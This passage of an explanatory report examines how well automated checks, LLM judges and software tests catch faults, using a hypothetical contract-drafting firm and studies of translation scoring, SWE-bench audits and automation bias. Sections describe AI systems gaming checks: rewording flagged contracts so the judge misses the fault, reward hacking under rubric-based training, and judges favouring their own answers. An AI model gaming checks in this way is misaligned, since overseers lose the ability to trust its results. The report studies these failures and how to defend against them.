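| 4 to 6.99 | Borderline | May be usable, but needs revision before publication |
| 7 to 9.99 | Poor | Unfit for publication |
| 10 or more | Unacceptable | Unfit for any use |

The firm's contract, with two major and six minor errors, would get 12 points and be unfit for any use. An evaluator penalises a repeated error only once, so a wrong term that appears in twenty clauses doesn't cause an otherwise good translation to fail. Prieto Ramos's example of a critical error is a translation that turned $870,941 in interest into $870.94 million. The limits are meant to be adapted, and a borderline translation might pass in a training course but fail in professional use.

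The American Translators Association (ATA) passes a passage in its certification exam if it has up to 17 error points and fails it at 18 or more, according to its *Grading Procedure*. Candidates translate two passages and must pass both. Two graders mark each exam, and a third marks it if they disagree. The marking form, ATA's *Framework 2017* (2020), has columns for errors worth up to 16 points and lets a grader subtract up to three points for exceptional translations. A passage with one 16-point error can therefore still pass, but two more one-point errors would fail it unless the grader had subtracted points. According to ATA, fewer than 20% of candidates pass.

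Limits from different systems are hard to compare. Mariana, Cox and Melby (2015), in *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, equate ATA's 18-point limit with an MQM score of 82%. Because MQM divides penalties by length, that holds only for a 100-word text. ATA's passages have 225 to 275 words, and 18 points in 250 words gives a raw score of 92.8. This comparison still ignores how the two systems weight errors, since an error with a 16-point penalty in the exam might have a penalty of 5 or 25 in MQM.

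A firm can't put any of these limits directly into the cost rule, because they are set in penalty points and the rule uses the probability of a serious fault. To estimate that probability, the firm can have a lawyer read a sample of contracts at each penalty level and record how many contain a serious fault.

### How much text is enough?

Evaluators often read only a sample of a long text, and a sample can be unusually good or bad by chance. Suppose an evaluator finds ten errors in 1,000 words. If errors fall independently and are equally likely throughout the text, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 errors per 1,000 words. A sample this size would contain ten or more errors about 3% of the time if the true rate were 5, and ten or fewer about 3% of the time if it were 18. If the client's limit is 10 errors per 1,000 words, the evaluator therefore can't tell whether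 the whole text is well within the limit or far over it.

A larger sample narrows the range. Fifty errors in 5,000 words is the same rate, but the plausible range is about 7 to 13 per 1,000. The real uncertainty is probably greater in both cases because, as Lommel and colleagues point out, translation errors are neither independent nor evenly spread. One misunderstood term can cause a series of errors in the same chapter.

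This uncertainty disappears if the evaluator reads the entire text. The lawyer who checks all 1,000 words of the German contract has counted its errors, apart from any she missed or misjudged. The range still matters if the firm uses that contract to predict the quality of the next one.

Lommel and colleagues consider ordinary MQM scoring suitable for samples of roughly 300 to 5,000 words. For samples under about 250 words, or one page, they recommend *statistical quality control*, the methods factories use to accept or reject large batches from small samples. Above 5,000 words, they recommend a scoring formula that tolerates fewer errors per page as the text gets longer.

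The lower limit seems too low. If a 300-word sample contains three errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 29 per 1,000 words. Lommel and colleagues themselves cite an earlier study which found that a stable rating requires more than 3,400 words, and they accept that even 2,000 words leave significant uncertainty. A firm can find the errors in a 300-word sample, but it can't use the score to judge the rest of the text.

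Statistical quality control calculates the risk of a wrong decision in each direction but does not remove it. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. Suppose the firm reads one 250-word page of a long manual and accepts the manual if the page has no more than two errors. A good manual, with 4 errors per 1,000 words, would fail about 8% of the time. A bad one, with 20 per 1,000, would pass about 12% of the time. If that is too risky, the firm can read more pages or allow fewer errors. The MQM Council stresses, in an announcement carried by the industry news site Slator, that the result is a risk assessment and not a quality rating.

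This is a sound way to tret short samples, and less misleading than giving a single sentence a score of 87. It is still mostly a proposal, though, because Lommel and colleagues leave developing simple methods for translation to future work. The ATA exam handles the problem more simply, with two passages and two graders.

The case for a stricter limit on long texts comes from evaluators' reactions. One large buyer of translations found that its evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but wanted to fail a seven-page sample at three or four such errors rather than seven. Lommel and colleagues report the same pattern in surveys of quality specialists and explain it by priming, meaning that readers become more alert to errors after seeing several. The surveys are weak evidence for this, because the researchers recommended telling respondents not to scale their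 answers with length. Readers may also have a good reason to be stricter, since seven serious errors can do more damage than one, even when they are spread over more pages.

### The best setting depends on the reviewer

The cost rule treats the check's verdict as the final decision, apart from any faults the expert misses. But when a person works with the check's marks, changing the pass mark can also change how well they work. A smoke detector that goes off at the slightest trace of smoke misses fewer fires, but people may learn to ignore it and end up less safe. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton use this example in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (2021) to argue that alerting tools should be judged by their effect on the user's final decisions.

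They tested the idea with 47 participants, mostly students, who corrected spelling errors in four passages of about 650 words each, two easy and two difficult. A simulated spell-checker highlighted suspicious words in red without suggesting corrections, and participants knew it could make mistakes. Each participant edited one easy and one difficult passage with a sensitive setting and the other two with a more selective setting.

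In the easy passages, the sensitive setting highlighted all 13 misspelled words and 9 correct ones. The selective setting missed 6 misspellings and highlighted only 3 correct words. Each setting therefore made nine mistakes, and in the difficult passages each made twelve. A test of the spell-checker alone that counted all mistakes equally would have given no reason to prefer either setting.

The averages also differed little. Participants left 6.8 errors in the easy passages with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the selective one, and 11.6 and 12.0 in the difficult passages. But which setting worked better depended on the editor's skill and the passage's difficulty. On the easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the selective one. On the difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive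 setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

There is fairly good evidence that the best setting depended on ability and difficulty together. Gadala and colleagues tested this in four ways, using two measures of ability and two ways of counting errors. Three of the results were statistically significant, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. The evidence that ability alone mattered is much weaker, because only one of eight tests gave a significant result. That test measured ability by the number of errors participants left in the same four passages, so the measure was not independent of the result it was supposed to predict.

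Participants could not reliably tell which setting helped them. Among the 35 who expressed a preference, the better spellers were no more likely to choose well, and nor were those for whom the setting made the largest difference. But participants never adjusted the setting themselves or saw their results, so feedback might have improved their choices.

A spelling test with students can't show which setting would suit lawyers who review contracts. Gadala and colleagues accept this and recommend that organisations test each tool with its own users and tasks. Their experiment shows that two settings with the same number of mistakes can lead to different final results, and that the better setting may differ from person to person.

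Suppose a developer makes the contract check more sensitive, so that it flags 90 of the 100 faulty contracts instead of 80, but also flags 200 sound ones instead of 45. If the lawyer finds the fault in 95% of the faulty contracts she receives under the old setting, she catches 76. If the extra false alarms make her read faster and she finds only 80% under the new one, she catches 72. The check detects more faults, but the firm publishes four more faulty contracts and pays for 165 more reviews.

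The cost rule therefore gives a sensible starting point, but the firm has to test the pass mark with the people who will use it. It can give its lawyers contracts whose faults it already knows, try two or three pass marks, and count the faults that remain after review and the hours spent reviewing. The test should include simple and difficult contracts, and new and experienced reviewers, because a single average could hide that a pass mark helps one group and harms the other.

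## Which faults get past the checks?

Of the 875 contracts that passed the firm's check, 20 contained a serious fault. A stricter pass mark would stop some of these contracts, but only those whose fault lowered the score. A fault may not affect the score for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

The simplest reason a fault gets past the checks is that no criterion covers it. For example, a rubric may require a return address without requiring that the address be real.

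A criterion can also be wrong or out of date. A rubric from 2025, for example, would not require mentioning the withdrawal button.

Sometimes the judge misapplies a correct criterion. For example, it may pass a clause that starts the withdrawal period from the first delivery, even though the rubric requires it to start from the last.

The drafting system and the judge can also be prone to the same mistakes, most obviously when they are the same language model. If that model tends to treat 14 days as the deadline for a notice of withdrawal to arrive, when the buyer only has to send it by then, it will write an unlawful clause and then approve it.

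Finally, the AI system may have shaped the contract to satisfy the check. Suppose the judge flags the withdrawal clause as unclear. The AI system adds the heading "How to withdraw in three easy steps" above the same confusing text, and the judge passes it.

### How judges misread a criterion

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which an LLM judge accepted that an answer to a medical or scientific question met a criterion, but three stronger models all disagreed. A language model described what had gone wrong in each case, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size.

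In 36% of the cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, the rubric might require "14 days from the last delivery" and the judge might pass a clause that gave 14 days from the order. In 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it didn't state. It might infer from a promise to refund "the purchase" that the seller also refunds the delivery charge. In the other 29%, the judge accepted something merely related, such as a paragraph about the voluntary *Garantie* when the criterion asked for the buyer's statutory rights.

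GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two judges, made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but each kind made up nearly the same share of both judges' mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mistakes reflect fundamental limits of checking work against a rubric. However, OpenAI made both judges, so the similarity may partly reflect how the company trains its models. The most common kind of mistake is another reason to give each requirement its own criterion.

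The rate of false passes also depends heavily on which model is the judge. Measured against the majority vote of the three stronger models, GPT-5 wrongly passed a criterion in about 4% of its verdicts. GPT-4o-mini did so in 10% of its verdicts on medical answers and 20% on scientific ones, and a small Qwen model did so in 37% and 31%. These percentages include verdicts on criteria that the answers met, so the share of false passes among the criteria that the answers failed must have been higher.

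### Software tests that reject sound work

Software is the best-measured case, because programmers have long used automated tests to judge code and can also read the code to check the results. SWE-bench is a collection of real problems from open-source projects. An AI system receives a description of a problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, then changes the code without seeing the tests. The tests check whether the problem is gone and whether the rest of the program still works. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset, after engineers had screened 1,699 problems for faulty tests and descriptions.

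The screening of SWE-bench Verified missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that reject correct work.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that were missing from the description. One test checked for a function called `get_annotation`, so it failed any program that fixed the problem but gave the function a different name. In 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those in the description. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

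These findings concern false alarms. OpenAI chose to audit problems that a good model kept failing, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole collection. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the 500, but nobody checked the 362 problems outside the audit in the same way.

The audit also gave a reason to doubt the passes. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory, since the projects are public and developers train models on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The code may have been good, so this isn't necessarily a false pass, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a problem it hadn't seen.

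OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and by their labels 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

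Most of the flaws again cause false alarms, because the tests are too strict or the descriptions mislead or leave out requirements. A minority cause false passes, because the tests cover too little of the requested feature to catch an incomplete solution. The agents' review found this to be the main flaw in 4.1% of all tasks, while the engineers found it in 9.4%, the largest disagreement between them. A missing test may be harder to notice because, unlike an overly strict one, it doesn't produce failed attempts that somebody can investigate.

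The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, these models must have passed some of the broken ones. They could have guessed or remembered details that the tasks left out, or submitted incomplete work that the tests accepted.

### Code that passes but that nobody would accept

The most direct evidence on false passes in software comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the research organisation METR. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models and decided whether they would merge each one, meaning accept it into the project. Of these changes, 265 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

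The reviewers also judged 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR divided the models' results by 68%. Even after this correction, roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

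The maintainers' three main reasons were that some changes did not solve the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Tests should catch the first two faults, so changes with those faults are false passes by any definition. Tests of whether a program works do not check style, so a badly written change is a false pass only if the standard is code that a maintainer would accept. Similarly, a draft contract could meet every criterion and still not be one that the lawyer would sign.

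Some of METR's choices favoured the models. The maintainers knew that the changes had passed automated tests, and METR asked them to ignore that the models had supplied no tests of their own. But each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share could be lower for current systems.

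METR also looked for false alarms and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a good change in only 1 of 27 problems, though with so few problems the true rate could be as high as 19%. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing and asked whether their tests could reject correct work, while METR asked whether the tests had actually rejected particular good changes.

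The kind of error an audit can find depends largely on which results it samples. OpenAI's first audit began with failures and found false alarms, while METR mainly examined passes and found false passes. If the firm's lawyer reads only flagged contracts, she will learn how many of the flags are false alarms but not which faults the check misses.

### When the second model makes the same mistake

A firm might try to catch more faults by adding a second judge. Whether this works depends on what the second judge does with the contracts that the first one wrongly accepted. For one judge, the chance that a contract is faulty and still passes is

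Pr(wrong and accepted) = Pr(wrong) × Pr(accepted given wrong)

In the firm's case this is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 20 contracts in 1,000. Suppose a second judge also misses 20% of faulty contracts. If its misses are independent of the first judge's, it will catch 16 of the 20, and only 4 will pass both. If it misses the same ones, all 20 will pass. Separate tests would show the same 20% miss rate in either case, so the firm has to give both judges the same faulty contracts and count how many get past both.

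A second judge also adds false alarms. If each judge independently flags 5% of the 900 sound contracts, the lawyer receives about 88 of them instead of 45. If the two judges always make the same mistakes, she receives no extra false alarms, but the second judge doesn't catch any more faulty contracts.

Several studies suggest that a model is a poor judge of its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used programming problems and instruction-following tests, where a program can check whether an answer meets each criterion. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark it as met if they had written the answer themselves. If the same were true of contracts, a judge that misses 20% of other systems' faulty contracts would miss more than 30% of its own.

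This is strong evidence because the criteria did not depend on taste. The researchers also found that self-preference could change a model's score on HealthBench by up to 10 points. Using several judges together reduced the effect but did not remove it.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar preference in rankings of medical answers. A good model might rank its own answers highly because they are good, so the study compared how each judge ranked its own answers with how the other judges ranked the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of all judgments.

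The judges did not know which model had written each answer, so hiding the name doesn't solve the problem. The researchers think a model doesn't need to recognise its own kind of output to favour it. The preference was about as strong for answers by other models from the same family, and seven of eight judges still showed it when the researchers removed the rubric. A firm that wants a second opinion should choose a judge from a different developer, but still test whether the two models miss the same faults.

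### Revising until everything passes

So far, we have considered a check that runs once on each contract. In practice, a firm may send a flagged contract back to the AI system until it passes. The value of a pass then depends on what the system does between attempts.

Suppose the system redrafts each flagged contract from scratch until it passes. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being faulty, 2.3% of the final contracts will be faulty, the same share as among those that passed the first time. But the attempts may not be independent. If the same 100 contracts come out faulty every time because their subject is difficult, and the check misses the fault in one attempt out of five, all 100 will eventually pass. Then 10% of the final contracts will be faulty, the same share as with no check.

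Revising the flagged contracts instead can hide faults from the check. The check flagged 125 contracts, of which 80 were faulty. Suppose the AI system repairs 60 of those 80 but only rewords the other 20 until the check no longer detects the fault. All 1,000 contracts now pass, but 40 of them (4%) are still faulty, including the 20 that the check missed in the first round.

Of the 125 revised contracts, 20 (16%) are faulty, compared with 2.3% of the contracts that passed at the first attempt. If the lawyer should read any contract with more than a 4.8% risk of being faulty, she should read all the revised ones. She can identify them only if the firm has kept a record of the first verdict.

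### What happens in training

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. After thousands of adjustments, the model may have learned to write better answers, or answers that this judge overrates. The second outcome is known as *reward hacking*. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score as a sum:

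judge's score = true quality + judge's bias + random error

Training can increase the score by raising either true quality or the bias term. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a model on new questions throughout its training, using both the judge from training and a stronger model from another developer. On medical questions, the scores from both judges rose at first. The scores from the stronger judge then peaked at about 31% and declined, while those from the training judge kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell from about 68% to 46%.

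The stronger judge's scores fell while the other judge's rose. Strictness alone wouldn't explain this, because a stricter judge would have given lower scores throughout. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge could have made different errors as the answers changed. But they also found that the model's answers became more uniform and template-like, which fits reward hacking better.

At each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria the three stronger models unanimously rejected. This share depended heavily on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

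Some faults got past even a better judge because the rubrics didn't cover them. The three stronger models compared a model's answers before and after it was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much too long.

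About 90% of the points in these rubrics were for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can list what an answer should contain, but not every way it could be wrong. If the rubric for the German contract rewarded each topic the contract covers and deducted nothing for false statements, a system trained on it could learn to add clauses whether or not they were right.

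Both research groups trained fairly small models and used language models for all the judging. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the three stronger judge models agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another, but models and people may still differ over what makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. The two studies are good evidence that training can raise a rubric score while other measures of quality fall, but they can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial drafting system.

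### Withholding some of the criteria

The firm can keep some of its criteria from the AI system, as teachers keep exam questions secret. A student who knows the questions can do well without knowing the subject. If the lawyer writes 20 criteria, she can let the system use 14 to revise its drafts and keep 6 for a final test. She should score the drafts on both sets before and after revision. If the score on the 14 rises from 80 to 98 and the score on the other 6 stays at 80, the revision has probably made the contracts fit those 14 criteria without otherwise improving them.

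The withheld criteria lose their value once the AI system receives feedback based on them, so the lawyer has to replace them from time to time. The withheld criteria also can't reveal a fault that neither set covers.

Yang and colleagues tested a related method, leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step of training so that the model could not rely on any one criterion counting every time. For their largest model, leaving out half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave over the last third of training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The gains for smaller models varied, and in one case there was none.

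The method slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when the rubric was complete. Even without the method, the score had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping at the peak would have worked better than training longer with some of the criteria left out. Knowing when to stop requires a separate judge, because the training judge's score keeps rising after the peak. Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge only at intervals because it cost 20 times as much per word.

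### Auditing the passes

An audit should include a random sample of contracts that passed, read by a lawyer who doesn't rely on the rubric. This can take a lot of work if faults are rare. If 2.3% of the passed contracts are faulty, she has to read about 130 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty contract. She can find faults faster by adding riskier contracts, such as those the AI system revised after a flag or those that fall under a recently amended law. She should count these separately, because including them would make the overall fault rate look higher than it is.

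When a reviewer finds a fault, she should record why it passed, because whether to change the rubric or the judge depends on the cause. Some rubric repairs can be made before any contract is checked. *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, presents a method for repairing faulty criteria before anyone trains a model on them.

Language models can help with audits, but the SWE-bench Pro audit suggests that they shouldn't replace people. The agents could run programs and inspect files, and the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. But the agents reported inadequate tests, the flaw that lets faulty work pass, less than half as often as the engineers did.

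### Checks that read other evidence

A second judge that reads only the finished contract can rely on little besides the text and its training. A check can be more independent if it consults something the drafting system did not produce, such as the text of the law, the firm's delivery records or a register of addresses. It could then catch an invented return address, even if the same model drafted and judged the contract.

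In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed attempts by teams of AI agents at tasks with many steps. In 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, such as a search result that contradicted an agent's assumption. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. The researchers concluded that better controls could have prevented most of the failures, including independent judges that read the unused evidence and repeated checks of the agents' assumptions against the outside world.

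This result, based on a language model's annotations of the records, shows where a check could have intervened. The researchers did not run the proposed judges, so the study doesn't measure how well they would work. Because the researchers selected failed attempts, the study also can't show how often the judges would flag sound work.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check. A program splits a medical answer into single factual claims, searches authoritative sources for evidence on each, and has two judges compare the claim with the evidence. The developers chose this design because a model that relies on its own knowledge may use outdated facts or invent them.

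*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes that an AI system attach to every important claim a record of the claim's source and how to check it. For a measurement or a quotation, an ordinary program fetches the source, compares it with the claim and returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". Anyone can repeat the comparison later and get the same result, which is not true of an LLM judge's opinion. In a small pilot with 100 programming problems, one group of LLM reviewers had false-positive rates that differed by about 40 percentage points between two sets of problems. The quality of the sets' model solutions may explain part of the difference.

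Like any lookup, such a comparison can't show that the source is the right one or still in force. If a claim is an inference from several provisions, the program needs either a formal rule or another language model to judge it, and using another model brings back the risk that both models make the same mistake.

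## Do reviewers miss more when an automated checker is running?

The lawyer who signs the German contract can still find a fault that every check missed. But she may read an unmarked clause less closely than if no checks had run, or notice something odd and assume that the checks would have flagged it if it were a real fault.

Some faults are hard for anyone to find, so researchers have compared people reviewing the same faults with and without a tool. The tools were a spelling checker, software that marks possible cancers, drug alerts and programs that mark translation errors.

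### Editing a business letter

In one experiment, 65 students at an American university edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five correct passages that it wrongly flagged, and five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" instead of "roll-out". The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker readers by their verbal scores on admissions tests, then counted the errors of each kind that remained in the edited letters.

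The checker helped students fix the errors it flagged. Weaker readers left many more of these errors than stronger readers when working without it, but with it both groups improved and did about equally well. Its false flags harmed both groups about equally by leading students to change correct text.

Stronger readers found many more of the errors that the checker fails to mark than weaker readers did when the checker was off. When it was on, the stronger readers missed about twice as many of these errors as they had with it off, and did no better than the weaker readers. The researchers concluded that good readers had become lazy and relied on the software to find errors.

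Gadala and colleagues suggest another explanation. A good reader might hesitate at "role-out", see that Word hasn't marked it as an error, and decide that it must be right. A weaker reader would not have hesitated, so the missing mark makes no difference to him. If this is correct, the good reader is still looking for errors but treats the missing mark as evidence that the word is right.

Deferring to an automated check can be reasonable. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a clause is unlawful. If the check flags 80% of unlawful clauses and 5% of lawful ones, and it doesn't flag this one, the chance falls to about 8%. But if the check doesn't test for this kind of fault, the chance is still 30%, so she has to know what the check covers to defer to it sensibly.

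The experiment used one letter and students who had little reason to care about it. Each combination of reading ability and checker setting averaged only about 16 students. The software was also weak; in a separate test, Word 2003 found only 6 of the 20 most common grammar errors. The result shows that an unreliable checker can mislead good readers, but not how large the effect would be for professionals using a better checker.

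### Reading mammograms

*Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that may show cancer. A specialist called a reader examines the mammogram and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002) treats the reader and the software as a single system. The system is more dependable if the two tend to miss different cancers.

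In a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection program, 50 readers examined 180 cases twice, once with the program's marks and once without. On average, the marks did not significantly change how many cancers the readers found or how many healthy patients they recalled. But the program missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond to its misses.

For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases. Half were cancers, and the researchers deliberately included many that the program missed. Twenty readers from the trial examined the cases with the program's marks. They found so few cancers that the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same cases without CAD.

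| Cancers | Found with CAD | Found without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Program marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Program marked only other areas (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Program marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

The researchers added the second group later, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers without CAD found more of every kind of cancer, including those the program had marked. They also recalled 14% of the healthy patients, compared with 10% for the readers with CAD, so they may have found more cancers just because they were more willing to recall people.

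That probably explains only part of the difference. The gap was 25 percentage points for cancers in cases with no marks, but 9 points for correctly marked cancers. The readers without CAD were not obviously better qualified either, since 6 of the 19 were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 readers with CAD. Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers found 33% of the cancers in cases with no marks when they used CAD and 54% when they did not.

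The readers with CAD had instructions to look at the X-rays as usual before looking at the marks. Alberdi and colleagues think some stopped searching too early when there were no marks. Others may have seen something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the program hadn't marked it. The program was designed to draw attention to suspicious areas, not to help readers decide whether those areas were cancer.

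The program missed two thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about a third or less in the sets the readers had seen before. The researchers did not tell the readers this, so that the readers would not change their habits. Of the ten readers who completed a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial. The experiment shows what can happen when a tool becomes less reliable without its users knowing. The German firm's lawyer would be in that position if consumer law changed and nobody updated the check.

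### Who lost most?

The trial's average result could have hidden gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial to find out. Using only the readings done without CAD, they measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it, and each reader's ability as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy patients recalled. They then fitted a statistical model and used its results to divide the readers and cancers into groups.

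With computer-aided detection (CAD), the 44 less able readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six most able readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. These six had found about 40% of the difficult cancers without CAD, so with it they missed more than a third of those they would otherwise have found.

This fits the experiment with the business letter, in which the stronger readers also had the largest drop in catching unmarked errors. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the drop could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 26 points, and the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing where the effects were large.

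Luck may also explain part of the loss. The six readers were classed as the most able based on the same unaided readings that served as the baseline. Some had probably done unusually well in those readings and would have done worse in any others, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues discount this explanation because the correlation between a reader's ability and the share of cancers found without CAD was not statistically significant. But it missed significance only narrowly (p = 0.08), so the result doesn't rule out luck.

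Other studies found smaller losses. The medical publication Patient Care reports one in which doctors found 37.4% of the cancers that CAD didn't mark when they worked without it, but only 30.1% when they used it, counting cancers that developed within a year. For cancers that CAD did mark, the rates were almost the same, at 82.7% without it and 83.1% with it. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites a study of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, in which doctors found 87.3% of cancers without CAD and 85.3% with it. This second study found no benefit from CAD, but we can't tell from an overall average whether missing marks misled the doctors.

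### Prescribing with alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* has the strongest design of the medical studies, because every participant worked both with and without the tool. In a simulated system, 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree prescribed drugs for nine made-up patients. Each patient's drug list contained one error serious enough that the student should not prescribe the drug. The system gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the error for another three, and for the last three missed the error and flagged a safe drug instead. The researchers randomly varied which patients were in each group.

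Students missed 49% of errors without alerts, 8% when the alert was correct, and 78% when the system failed to flag the error. They also left out the safe drug in 64% of cases where the system wrongly flagged it, compared with 7% without alerts.

The students had been told that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should always consult the built-in drug reference, which was easy to open and would have revealed the errors. Neither interruptions nor longer drug lists had a detectable effect on how often students deferred, so the failures don't seem to depend on a hectic workplace.

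The experiment can't separate the effect of a missing alert from that of a false one, because the two always occurred together. A student who removed the wrongly flagged drug may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. Someone reviewing a document with no flags would not have that reason to stop. The participants were also students with little experience of prescribing, and no real patients were at risk.

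### Translators who start from a program's marks

The evidence from translation is more encouraging. It comes from annotators who mark errors so that researchers can compare translation systems. If a program fills in some marks beforehand, annotators can delete or correct them and mark errors it missed.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had 21 professional translators mark errors in English-to-German machine translations, with or without initial marks from GEMBA, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors. With GEMBA's marks, the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but the time per segment (18 words on average) fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. The time per error fell more mainly because there were more marks. Annotators who started with GEMBA's marks ended with about 1.6 per segment, most of them supplied by GEMBA, compared with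 about 0.5 for those who started with none.

To test for deference, Zouhar and colleagues added errors to some translations after GEMBA had checked them, so the new errors were unmarked. One sentence became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." Annotators who had GEMBA's marks found 71% of these errors, while annotators without them found 56%. Those with the marks also accepted fewer of them in the document after an altered one (73%) than in the document before it (84%), and they made as many corrections at the end of the job as at the beginning. The researchers concluded that automation bias was low.

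In the same test, the annotators also gave each translation an overall score. Those without GEMBA's marks scored the spoiled version below the original 86% of the time, compared with 76% for those with the marks. The marks may therefore have made annotators better at pointing to the fault but less likely to take it into account in the score.

When GEMBA marked no errors in a segment, annotators added none in nearly nine cases out of ten. This may be because GEMBA misses little, as Zouhar and colleagues infer, or because the annotators trusted it too much. To tell which, we would need to know how many errors unaided annotators marked in the same segments.

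Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, mainly tested whether reviewers accept false error marks, the opposite of missing an error. Professional translators reviewed marks made by themselves, a colleague or one of two programs based on language models, without knowing which. In one document for each language pair, the researchers had added false marks on words that three earlier annotators had all left unmarked. Translators kept 13% of these unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. One translator kept 79%, so an average can hide a reviewer who accepts most false marks.

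The translators seem to have kept looking for errors the programs hadn't marked. Unaided annotators marked about 2.7 errors for every one the programs marked. Translators who started from the programs' marks, deleting some and adding others, ended with roughly 2.5 per program mark in Chinese to English and 2.8 in English to German. These approximate totals don't show whether both groups found the same errors. But the translators' marks also agreed slightly better with marks that people had checked twice, which would be unlikely if the programs had seriously misled them. Starting from the programs' marks saved only 12% of the time in one language pair and 2% in the other.

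### Why the results differ

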